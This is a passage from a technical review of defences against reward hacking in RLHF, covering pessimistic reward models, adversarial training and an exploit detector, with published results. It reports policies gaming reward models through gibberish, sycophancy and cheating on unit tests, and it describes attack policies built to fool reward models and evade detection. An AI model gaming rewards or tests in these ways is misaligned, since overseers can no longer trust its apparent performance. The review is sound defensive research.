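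One way to avoid most of this loss is to penalize only uncertainty above the range found in ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues use a similar threshold, 1.96 standard deviations above the starting policy's average, to select exploits for adversarial training. They conclude that penalizing uncertainty directly during policy training is not ideal.

A threshold doesn't help good but unusual answers, which may cause as much disagreement as exploits do. The −0.70 correlation is weak evidence about these answers, because the adversarial policy searched for responses that one model scored highly and the other scored low. Such a search finds bad responses and few if any excellent ones, so the correlation would probably be weaker across all unfamiliar responses. To estimate how often a penalty demotes good answers, a developer could ask people to judge a sample of the responses it demotes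 most and count how many are good.

The paper is also unclear about which quantity it correlated with the gold score. It uses one symbol both for the gap between the two models' scores and for the first score minus a multiple of the second. If the figures refer to the latter, part of the −0.70 reflects the second model's ability to recognize bad responses, which would not help a variance penalty in the same way.

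### Getting uncertainty from a single reward model

Developers can estimate uncertainty without an ensemble by treating only the reward model's last layer as uncertain. This layer, the reward head, usually computes the score as a weighted sum of features φ that the rest of the network produces. The Laplace approximation replaces the trained weights with a normal distribution centred on them. The distribution is narrow in directions where changing the weights would quickly make the training loss worse, and wide where the loss would hardly change. With H for the matrix of second derivatives that measures this, the variance of a response's score is

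φᵀ H⁻¹ φ

The variance is large for a response whose features combine in a way that the comparisons did little to test.

The extra compute is small. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds the approximation to a finished reward model with a head of about 512 parameters. Computing H takes a full pass over the comparisons, and another whenever the developer adds data. Scoring a response then takes one pass through the network and one matrix calculation. With 2,048 features, that calculation needs about 4 million multiplications, while a network of 1.3 billion parameters needs over a billion for each token.

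Knowing the uncertainty in the reward does not change training if the developer still uses the average score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows this for a variant of GRPO, in which training makes a response more likely if its score is above its group's average and less likely if it is below. Averaging this difference over the uncertain weights gives the original difference, so the policy update stays the same. But the developer can use the uncertainty to calculate the chance that the difference has the wrong sign, in which case the update would push the policy in the wrong direction. If a response scores 0.5 above its group's average and the standard deviation of that difference is also 0.5, the chance is 16%.

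Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) tested a pessimistic rule of this type in best-of-n sampling, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They trained a head with 2,048 features on about 42,000 comparisons, less a fifth that they held back, and allowed for some annotators being more reliable than others. They then chose the response with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the score minus a multiple of its standard deviation, instead of the one with the highest score. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward on 805 prompts.

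| n | Highest score | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower bound raised the gold reward by 2 to 6 points at every n. But between n = 40 and n = 128 the gold reward fell by 50 points with either rule, so this form of pessimism did almost nothing to prevent overoptimization. Liu and colleagues also added the lower bound to three other versions of best-of-n sampling. Of all 20 comparisons, the lower bound did worse in three, and most of its gains were small.

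A likely reason is that the method takes the features as given. If the network represents an exploit and a good answer almost identically, the head will assign both the same confidence. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for a Bloody Mary recipe. The confidence interval for the difference between two answers' scores ran from 0.38 to 2.71, so by their test the first answer was better. That answer gave a recipe for a different drink, made with tequila instead of vodka. It may still have been the better of the two, since the other drifted into an unrelated message. But the interval measures how well the comparisons determine the head's weights, not whether an answer does what the user asked.

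Other reward models output a distribution of scores. Hahami and colleagues describe one that learns the distribution's quantiles, so that a developer can optimize a low quantile instead of the mean. But a distribution can be wide either because the reward model had too little data or because people disagree about the response, as they might about a joke. More data reduces only the first kind of uncertainty. A policy penalized for the second kind will learn to avoid anything divisive, including answers that many users would have liked best.

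### Pessimism in best-of-n sampling

A different estimate of uncertainty gave much better protection in best-of-n sampling. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call their method caution because it reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards reinforcement-learning agents for exploring unfamiliar situations. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical responses from the policy. When the prediction is poor, the response is probably unlike those typical ones, so the method lowers its score by a multiple of the squared prediction error.

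The test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a general-purpose reward model, and judged answers only by whether they were correct. The small network was trained only on responses to training problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

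| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points at n = 512 but only 3.3 at the best n, so a developer who could already choose n well would gain about a third as much. The penalty showed no sign of holding back good answers, even at its peak.

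The middle column makes the result harder to generalize. Choosing the most typical response, ignoring the reward model's score, beat the reward model on all three tasks and beat the combination on two. This reward model was evidently a poor judge of these problems. On mathematics problems that the policy can often solve, a typical answer has a good chance of being right. Preferring typical answers would hurt in creative writing, or on a problem that the policy solves only once in a hundred attempts.

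Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. A simple format check might have achieved part of this.

On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues also varied the penalty's weight from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone). The comparison method in the table predicts a random network's features instead of the reward model's.

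| Weight of the penalty | Caution, best n | Caution, n = 512 | Random features, best n | Random features, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 72.1% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 78.1% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% | 77.0% | 72.9% |

With random features, every increase in the weight lowered peak quality. A poor measure of uncertainty can therefore reduce quality at the best n while still appearing to help at a large n, where quality has already collapsed under the reward model alone.

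A more accurate prediction network did not help. Networks with the full architecture had about half the prediction error of the lightweight ones, but their peak accuracy was 80.3% to 80.4%, compared with 81.5% to 82.7% for the lightweight ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a network that is too accurate also predicts the features of unfamiliar responses, and so fails to flag them.

The method needs two extra passes per response, one through the prediction network and one through the layers that supply the features. Both can run in parallel with scoring, and they add compute of the same order as scoring itself. Training the prediction network requires prompts and sampled responses but no human labels.

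#### Taking the minimum over policies

PEPO, a method from Barla and colleagues, applies pessimism to the policy's own probabilities and has no separate reward model. It splits the comparisons into parts and trains a policy on each with a cautious version of DPO. When generating a response, it uses the lowest probability any policy gives, apart from an adjustment that puts the policies on the same scale.

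Suppose one policy gives response A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, while another gives A with 0.5 and C with 0.5. Ignoring the adjustment, the minimum is 0.5 for A and zero for B and C, so the combined policy always gives A. If B is an excellent answer that only the first policy learned, users will never see it.

Exact sampling from this combination draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others. In the example, half of the draws are rejected, so each answer takes two attempts on average. Users wait longer when the policies agree less. Barla and colleagues mostly used an approximation that combines the policies one token at a time. This was faster but lost some quality, and it was still slower than ordinary DPO.

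With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the PEPO approximation had a 76.1% win rate against the starting model, as scored by the judge, compared with 70.7% for the better of two other methods that resist overoptimization. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the rates were 87.2% and 82.8%. These figures compare each method at its best point in training. Two or three policies were enough to stop the decline seen with DPO. Using more policies made the results worse in two of the models, because each policy then trained on fewer comparisons.

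### Fine-tuning the reward model to be pessimistic

A penalty requires an estimate of uncertainty for every response. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* avoids this by changing the reward model itself, in a method called pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET). It sets up a minimax problem, in which a policy tries to maximize a quantity and the reward model tries to minimize it:

min over r, max over π of ( average r for π − average r for π_ref ) + c · L(r)

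Here L(r) is the ordinary training loss on the comparisons, and c is 10. The policy is trained to find responses that score well above the reference policy's, while the reward model is trained to shrink that lead. The loss term penalizes scores that disagree with people's preferences. Without it, the reward model could lower the policy's scores relative to the reference policy's without limit.

Solving such problems is usually unstable, since the policy and the reward model both keep changing. PET restricts the policy to best-of-n sampling, which makes the inner maximization trivial. Out of any n responses, the one with the highest score under r is by definition the best choice for maximizing r. The procedure is then as follows:

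1. Train an ordinary reward model on the comparisons.
2. For each prompt in a batch, draw 64 responses and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
3. Draw another response from the reference policy.
4. Adjust the reward model to reduce the first response's lead over the second, plus 10 times the loss on a batch of comparisons.
5. Repeat for one pass through the data, then train the policy against the finished reward model.

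To see how this affects good responses in a simplified case, suppose that the reference policy's response is ordinary, that the 64 samples always include a better one, and that people prefer the better one with probability p. At the minimum of the objective, the reward model predicts this probability to be p − 1/c, which is p − 0.1 here. If people prefer the better response 88% of the time, its reward lead shrinks from 2 points to about 1.3. If they prefer it 60% of the time or less, the two responses get the same reward, so the reward doesn't train the policy to favor the better one.

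If an exploit appears in no comparison, the comparison data does not keep its score up. Training lowers the score until sampling no longer favors the exploit, then stops pushing it down directly. The exploit could therefore end up scoring just below the better response and still above the ordinary one. Real reward models share parameters between responses, and the experiment used a very low learning rate, so the actual changes may be quite different. The fine-tuned model fitted the comparisons about as well as the original did.

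The paper also proves that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy whose responses the comparisons cover, with a gap that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that at least one available reward model is exactly right. The guarantee does not apply to good responses that are unlike the data.

PET takes much more sampling than ordinary reward-model training because it generates 65 responses for every prompt before policy training begins. The finished model takes no more compute to run than the original, whereas an ensemble or a separate uncertainty model requires extra scoring throughout policy training.

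### What happens when developers combine safeguards

The PET experiment tested an ordinary and a pessimistic reward model, each with and without a KL penalty. It used PPO to train 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, with a KL coefficient of 0.05 in the runs that had the penalty. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared each summary with a human-written one. The table gives each policy's win rate and its KL divergence from the reference policy.

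| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

Either the KL penalty or PET alone was enough to prevent collapse and produce a good policy. Using both gave a win rate 4.2 percentage points lower than the KL penalty alone and 4.8 points lower than PET alone. Measured from the starting policy's 25.6% win rate, adding the second safeguard lost roughly 30% of the improvement achieved with the first.

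The policy trained with both the pessimistic reward and the KL penalty moved slightly further from its starting point than the one trained with the KL penalty alone, so the KL figures don't support the explanation that the two restraints kept it too close to the start. It still improved less, which suggests that the pessimistic scores gave it a worse direction at short distances. The same paper's best-of-n results suggest the opposite. With 64 samples, which is only about 3 nats of KL divergence, the pessimistic model won 39.2% of the time and the ordinary one 32.0%. This test may favour the pessimistic model, because PET trains the reward model against best-of-64 sampling.

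The experiment is too small to settle how much combining PET with a KL penalty hurts performance in general. It used the same KL coefficient for both reward models, although fine-tuning changes the spread of the scores and therefore the effect of a given coefficient. A lower coefficient might have removed some or all of the drop. A second random seed gave averages of 41.4% for PET alone and 40.5% for the KL penalty alone, but the combination was not rerun, so its 36.0% comes from a single run. PET's lead on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, also depended on the seed. PET scored 98.3 in the first run and averaged 96.1 over two, which implies about 93.9 in the second. DPO averaged 95.0.

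Compared against human summaries, PET alone did little better than a KL penalty alone, though it won 57.2% of direct comparisons between the two. Its policy moved more than 12 times as far from the reference policy as the KL-penalized policy did. The judge evaluated only summaries, and a policy that has changed this much could have become worse at other tasks.

Larger models show a similar conflict on some prompts and the opposite on others. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* trains a hardened reward model, InfoRM, that discards features of a response unrelated to people's preferences. The paper compares policies trained on InfoRM, with and without a KL penalty, against one trained on InfoRM with a different penalty. The table gives their win rates against that policy, with GPT-4 as judge and ties counted as half.

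| Starting model | Helpful, no KL | Helpful, with KL | Harmless, no KL | Harmless, with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 28% | 39% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 33% | 39% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48% | 33% | 42% | 48% |

Adding the KL penalty lowered the win rate by 11 to 20 percentage points on prompts that tested helpfulness and raised it by 6 to 8 points on prompts that tested harmlessness. A plausible reason is that InfoRM had already removed most exploits from answers to the helpfulness prompts, so the penalty mainly limited improvement there, while enough exploits remained in answers to the harmlessness prompts for the penalty to help. The comparison is indirect, and the size of the loss on helpfulness would depend on the KL coefficient.

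InfoRM's penalty worked better as a second safeguard. It measures how far a response lies from the starting model's responses in the reward model's internal features, adjusted for how much those responses normally vary in each direction. The paper shows that subtracting this distance is a form of pessimism. Judging by the columns without KL, the penalty made InfoRM slightly better on helpful prompts and clearly better on harmless ones. Unlike a KL penalty, it only slightly penalizes new wording that leaves these features unchanged, such as a harmless opening phrase.

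Combining a conservative reward model with a KL penalty can also work when the penalty is small, as it was with Coste and colleagues' ensembles. A developer who hardens a reward model should therefore lower the KL coefficient and retune it, and include a run with no KL penalty to check whether the penalty is still needed.

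## Training the reward model on exploits an attacker has found

An uncertainty penalty can also lower the scores of unusually good responses. Adversarial training is meant to lower only the scores of responses that the reward model overrates. PET does something similar with the responses that best-of-64 sampling selects, but the methods in this section search harder for overrated responses, using a policy or an editing program built to exploit the reward model.

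The procedure is a loop:

1. Attack the current reward model to produce candidate exploits.
2. Discard candidates that failed to fool it or that may be good responses.
3. Pair each remaining exploit with a better response to the same prompt.
4. Add the pairs to the original comparisons and retrain the reward model.
5. Attack the retrained model, and return to step 2 if the attack still works.
6. Stop when the attack fails or further rounds no longer improve the policy.

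Mistakes in steps 2 and 3 are the main danger to quality. If the attack finds a good response and the filter fails to remove it, retraining teaches the reward model to score that response lower.

### How Adv-RM finds and labels exploits

Bukharin and colleagues call their version of this loop Adv-RM. It uses two reward models, each scaled so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first, R₁, is the target. The second, R₂, serves as a rough check on quality. Reinforcement learning trains an attack policy, which earns this reward for a response y to a prompt x:

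R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

T(x) is the average R₁ score of the starting policy's responses to the prompt. The constant C, which was 25 in the experiments, is there to make the reward for fooling the target always higher than the reward for failing to. The weight λ was between 8 and 12.

A large λ keeps the attack policy away from good responses. Suppose R₁ and R₂ score one response at 4 and 1, and another at 1 and −2. The gap is 3 for each response, but both models rate the first above average, so it may well be good. With λ = 10, the attack policy receives a reward of −6 for the first response and 21 for the second.

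Bukharin and colleagues ran a simulated test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 8-billion-parameter targets. They counted an attack as a strict success if the target scored the response above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. On the training prompts, 92.9% of attacks succeeded. Weighting the two reward models equally reduced this to 16.4%, and removing the threshold T(x) reduced it to zero.

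The filter keeps a response only if R₁ scores it above T(x) and its R₁ − λR₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's responses. Without the filter, strict success fell to 73.3%. Bukharin and colleagues then pair each exploit with a response from the starting policy that R₁ scores above average, and label the exploit as rejected without having a person check the label.

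Some of the labels that mark an exploit as the worse response are probably wrong. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked three published reward models, human annotators agreed that the exploit was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs, in samples of about 50 pairs per model. The remaining pairs include ties, so up to about a fifth of the labels for the two harder targets would have been wrong or arbitrary.

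Using a language model to check the labels could discard many real exploits. For the target where people confirmed 83% of the attacks, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model only 24%. Labels are more reliable when correctness is clearly defined. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) applies adversarial training to reward models that judge single steps of a solution. An attacker corrupts a correct step, and both the attacker's reward and the reward model's depend on whether the resulting step is actually valid.

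The three published reward models had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Exploits for one model rarely worked on another, so developers need to attack their own reward model rather than rely on a shared library of exploits.

### What two rounds gained and cost

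Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds their attack no longer worked, and they stopped.

With human preference data and 8-billion-parameter models, policies trained on the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on an ordinary one. Peak quality rose only slightly in the simulated test, so the main benefit was that quality started to decline later.

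The hardened reward model also did slightly better on RewardBench, a set of comparisons in which the better response is known.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Chat-Hard | 61.2% | 64.0% |
| Safety | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Reasoning | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Overall | 83.3% | 84.0% |

Chat mostly contains pairs with an obvious difference in quality, while many pairs in Chat-Hard include a bad response that looks good. The model lost a net four of the 358 comparisons in Chat and gained a net 13 of the 456 in Chat-Hard. One would expect this pattern from training on deceptive responses, but the changes are small. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose a checkpoint of each reward model, so this isn't a fully independent test.

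Adv-RM tripled compute, from 224 to 672 hours on A100 processors. An ordinary project spends 32 hours on the reward model and 192 on the policy. Each of Adv-RM's two rounds adds another 224 hours, with 192 to train the attack policy and 32 to retrain the reward model. The total assumes one attack run per round. A developer who tried three values of λ in both rounds, as the paper's list of settings suggests, would need another 768 hours.

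The final policy was best with about 1,000 added pairs and worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that adding many pairs makes the reward model overfit because the exploits are too similar to each other.

It is less clear why the method delays the decline, because ordinary policies rarely produce the failures it trains against. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against the ordinary reward model for three times the best number of steps, and it achieved strict success on only 1.3% of held-out prompts. Most of its responses were still decent, with quirks such as too much formatting. These quirks and the gross failures may depend on the same features of the reward model, but the experiments didn't test this.

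### Attacks without a trained attacker

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, find a reward model's errors without the computation needed to train an attack policy by reinforcement learning. They generate each response one token at a time and use the reward model to choose among the most likely next tokens. To get bad responses that the reward model overrates, they start from a policy trained on reversed preferences and choose tokens that raise the score. They also get good responses that it underrates by starting from a well-trained policy and choosing tokens that lower the score.

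Training on good responses that the reward model underrates raises their scores, which could reduce one of the main drawbacks of hardening. Adv-RM, by contrast, only adds responses to reject.

Pathmanathan and Huang made these variants for the 5% of comparisons that the reward model fitted best, enlarging the dataset by about 10%. Preference accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each test set had 512 comparisons, so the hardened models got three fewer right on the first and nine fewer on the second, well within sampling error. The hardened models were on average less affected by padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly more affected by capitalized words.

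#### Whether protection carries over between attacks

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against one attack protects against others. Three of their attacks edit a rejected response until it outscores the preferred one:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words.
- Gradient-guided swaps use the reward model's own gradients to find replacement tokens that should raise the score.
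- Model-proposed swaps use a language model trained to fill in missing words, which suggests replacements that suit the context.

A fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the preferred response and succeeds if the score rises.

To train against an attack, they apply one edit to each response in a batch and add a penalty to the loss:

w · max(0, r(edited) − r(original))²

The penalty applies only when the random edit raises the score, and the weight w sets its strength. This method requires no attack policy or new labels, but it assumes that a random edit doesn't improve a response. Another method shifts the token embeddings in the direction that increases the loss, then trains on both the original and shifted versions. The combined method uses all of these except model-proposed swaps, which the researchers kept for testing.

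The table gives attack success rates for a 3-billion-parameter reward model at medium training strength, and preference accuracy averaged over two benchmarks. The first three attacks had up to 512 steps to succeed.

| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Model-proposed swaps | Inserted sentences | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
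| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Shifted representations | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

With combined training, simple edits succeeded about a third less often and inserted sentences almost never worked. Model-proposed swaps still worked almost every time, but they took an average of 83 steps, up from 49.

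The 97% figure may overstate the weakness, because a rejected response may no longer deserve rejection after dozens of word swaps. In one example from Tamber and colleagues, the swaps turned the end of a harmful answer into a warning that such requests are not allowed. A higher score is partly justified after such a change.

Training against one attack can also make another more effective. Training against shifts in the token representations raised the success rate of attacks that insert sentences from 2.3% to about 4% at both weak and strong settings, though it slightly lowered the rate at medium strength.

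Using a larger reward model or more training data does not reliably prevent exploits. Tamber and colleagues attacked three published reward models that were trained on 26 million comparisons and, as far as the researchers knew, had no adversarial training. Simple edits succeeded 86% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter model, 57% against the 3-billion one and 84% against the 8-billion one.

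#### Policies trained on the hardened model

Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies against ordinary and hardened reward models of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. With the strongest combined training and a KL coefficient of 0.01, the policy trained on the hardened model won 46.5% of comparisons and lost 42.5%. At a coefficient of 0.02, it won 45.8% and lost 38.9%. Both leads are statistically significant but narrow. Excluding ties, the policy won 52% of comparisons at the lower coefficient and 54% at the higher one.

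The policy improved even though this reward model did no better than the ordinary one on clean data (comparisons that no attack has altered). Its loss there rose from 0.157 to 0.158, and its preference accuracy barely changed, from 66.9% to 67.1%.

With either reward model, the policies did better relative to the starting model at a coefficient of 0.01 than at 0.02. The best coefficient for each reward model may be lower still, so the experiment does not establish which one produces the better policy when each is used at its best coefficient.

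Combined training of the 3-billion-parameter reward model took about 36 H100-hours. Testing it against just one attack, gradient-guided swaps, took another 24, because each attempt requires thousands of scores from the model.

### Teaching the reward model to ignore style

Developers can also harden a reward model without attacking it. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds comparisons that use responses to unrelated prompts. If the preferred response is the longer one in 80% of a dataset's comparisons, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens. The added comparisons make that shortcut less useful.

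For each prompt, they borrow the preferred and rejected responses from two other randomly chosen prompts. With the prompt's own two responses, that makes six, which can form 15 pairs:

- One is the original comparison, which keeps its label.
- Eight contain one response to the prompt and one borrowed response. The response to the prompt wins.
- Six contain two borrowed responses, and these count as ties.

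In the added pairs, a long, well-formatted response that answers the wrong question loses to a relevant response and ties with a short one that is equally irrelevant. Length and formatting therefore don't predict which response is preferred in these pairs.

The method probably helps by weakening the link between style and preference. It doesn't work by training the reward model to reject exploits that used to succeed against it, since unrelated responses had a 0% success rate when Bukharin and colleagues used them to attack their ordinary reward model. The link between style and preference could survive, though, because a reward model could learn to check relevance first and then favour the longer of two relevant answers. That rule would fit every added pair, as well as the bias in the original pairs.

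Published gains from this training are large. It raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which reads two responses together and picks the better one, from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained with DPO on the hardened model's judgements had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained on the ordinary model's judgements.

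The labelling rule assumes that even a rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues consider this reasonable because a language model usually wrote the response for that prompt. The assumption is riskier for safety data, because if the rejected response gives dangerous instructions, the rule trains the reward model to score them above a harmless answer to another prompt.

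This method also uses much more training data. In Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments, it used eight times the original number of comparisons, while their own method used 1.1 times. Bukharin and colleagues found this method a strong alternative to Adv-RM, although policies trained with Adv-RM remained stable for longer. They suggest using both.

### Whether robustness has to reduce accuracy

In image classification, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. To see why, suppose a classifier can use one feature, such as an object's shape, that indicates the right class 90% of the time and that an attacker can't change. It can also use 100 faint, independent texture features, each leaning towards the right class by 0.3 standard deviations. Averaging them cuts the noise to a tenth, so the average leans by three standard deviations and is right 99.9% of the time.

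An attacker who shifts every texture by 0.6 standard deviations makes the textures lean toward the wrong class, and their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that withstands this attack must ignore the textures and rely on shape, so its accuracy on unaltered images falls to 90%.

The same reasoning applies to a reward model when a feature, such as length, both predicts people's choices and is easy to manipulate. If people choose the longer of two otherwise equal responses 60% of the time, a reward model that ignores length will predict their choices less well. But gibberish and missing punctuation hardly ever occur in ordinary comparisons, so a reward model can learn to reject them without giving up anything useful.

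The published changes in accuracy are small or positive.

| Method | Reward model | Test data | Ordinary | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 8 billion | RewardBench | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | 7 billion | Helpful and harmless dialogue | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | 7 billion | BeaverTails | 68.8% | 67.0% |
| Tamber and colleagues, medium strength | 3 billion | Two benchmarks | 63.3% | 62.9% |
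| Tamber and colleagues, medium strength | 8 billion | Two benchmarks | 66.9% | 67.8% |
| Unrelated responses | 9 billion | RewardBench | 80.6% | 84.2% |

These results do not contradict the finding from image classifiers, because few of the tests could have revealed a large drop in accuracy. For each method in their table, Tamber and colleagues set the medium strength to the value that gave the lowest loss on clean validation data, and chose weak and strong settings that kept the loss below the ordinary model's. This is a sensible way to tune a reward model, but it leaves out the strengths at which accuracy was most likely to suffer. The resulting models were also far from robust. Simple edits still fooled the combined one 63% of the time.

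Adversarial examples can improve accuracy when they act as extra training data. Every method that Tamber and colleagues tried at medium strength reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's loss on clean data, from 0.184 to between 0.171 and 0.177, which suggests that ordinary training had overfitted. The benefit would probably shrink with more human comparisons. Other changes to training can also improve accuracy. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports better robustness and a gain of more than 5% on complex preference tasks from adding a term to the training loss.

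Some evidence counts against a steady tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. The most accurate 3-billion-parameter model in the sweep, at 64.3%, was the one trained most strongly against inserted sentences. An unrelated sentence is almost never a reason to prefer a response, so a reward model can stop rewarding it without losing accuracy. Accuracy is more likely to fall when the exploit exaggerates something that people do reward, such as agreement with the user.

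### Detecting exploits instead of retraining

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests exploits of this kind, including sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). The method trains a detector to recognize exploits and leaves the reward model unchanged. During policy training, it reduces the reward for responses that the detector flags as suspicious.

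The detector is a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters. It reads the reward model's internal features for a response and estimates the probability A that the response is genuine. An attack policy trains alongside it and earns

r + λ · log A

minus a KL penalty, where λ is 0.5. The attack policy therefore looks for responses that score highly and also escape detection.

The detector learns from preferred responses in the comparison data as genuine examples and from the attack policy's responses as exploits. Since some of the latter may be good, a filter selects those that score well above the preferred response and whose features differ from the rejected response's in an unusual direction. Once the detector is ready, the policy trains on

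r · A^γ

where γ is 2 or 3, depending on the task. With γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. (These are the detector's average values for genuine responses and exploits.)

The formula works only when rewards are positive. If an exploit scores −2 and the detector gives it A = 0.2, its reward rises to −0.08. Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, developers have to shift the scores above zero before using the detector.

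The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy is how often the policy gives in to a user who disputes a correct answer, and test gaming is how often it cheats on unit tests in a coding task. The win rate comes from the sycophancy experiment and is measured against the starting model.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Win rate | Test gaming | Coding tasks solved |
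|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | – | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 62.3% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 62.8% | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 66.2% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the new exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 64.8% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Detector | 36.4% | 78.6 | 71.8% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Compared with plain PPO, Adv-RM lowered helpfulness by 6.4 points, and retraining the reward model on the new attack policy's exploits lowered it by 8.8. Both still raised the win rate, so the overall effect was positive. Part of the drop in helpfulness may not be a real loss if the measure favours agreement.

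Adv-RM also left much of the sycophancy in place. Beigi and colleagues explain that its two reward models learn the same bias from the same data, so they do not disagree about sycophantic answers. Ensembles have the same problem with errors their members share.

The detector reduced sycophancy almost to the starting model's level and lowered helpfulness by only 0.6 points. Beigi and colleagues attribute its advantage over retraining to continuous monitoring, but this doesn't fully explain it, because the detector stays fixed during policy training and a retrained reward model also scores every response. A likelier reason is that the detector barely changes the scores of most ordinary answers, whereas retraining can shift all of them. The chosen values of γ were also the best on the same measures the table reports.

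#### False alarms

The detector wrongly flagged 6.8% of genuine responses in the sycophancy test, 4.4% in a test for excessive length and 5.6% in the coding test. It missed between 5.2% and 8.6% of exploits. The reward model had scored all these responses highly, so they were difficult cases.

False alarms matter more when exploits are rare. If 1% of a policy's high-scoring responses are sycophantic, about 88% of the responses the detector flags are false alarms, given its error rates. If 26% are sycophantic, only about 17% of the flagged responses are false alarms. A detector that runs from the first training step will therefore mostly penalize good answers until exploits become common.

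The adjustment also changes the ranking of answers that it doesn't flag. On average, genuine responses kept 79% to 82% of their reward, but the rank correlation between their rewards before and after the adjustment was only 0.58 to 0.75. Large differences in quality survive, but smaller ones may not. For example, if two good answers score 0.95 and 0.90, and the detector gives them A = 0.85 and A = 0.92, then with γ = 2 their rewards become 0.69 and 0.76, so the policy learns to prefer the second.

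Increasing either the detector's influence or the attack policy's strength too far does more harm than good. Raising γ above its best value kept reducing exploits but also suppressed good behaviour. Doubling the attack policy's weight on escaping detection, from 0.5 to 1, lowered sycophancy by 1.5 percentage points and helpfulness by 4.7 points. In the coding test, the same change lowered cheating by 0.9 points and the share of tasks solved by 2.6 points.

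The method took about 72 hours on eight A40 processors, and it needs access to the reward model's internal features. Beigi and colleagues also used task-specific measures to confirm that their genuine examples were sound, and a developer without such measures may get a less accurate detector.

### Signs of overfitting to one attack

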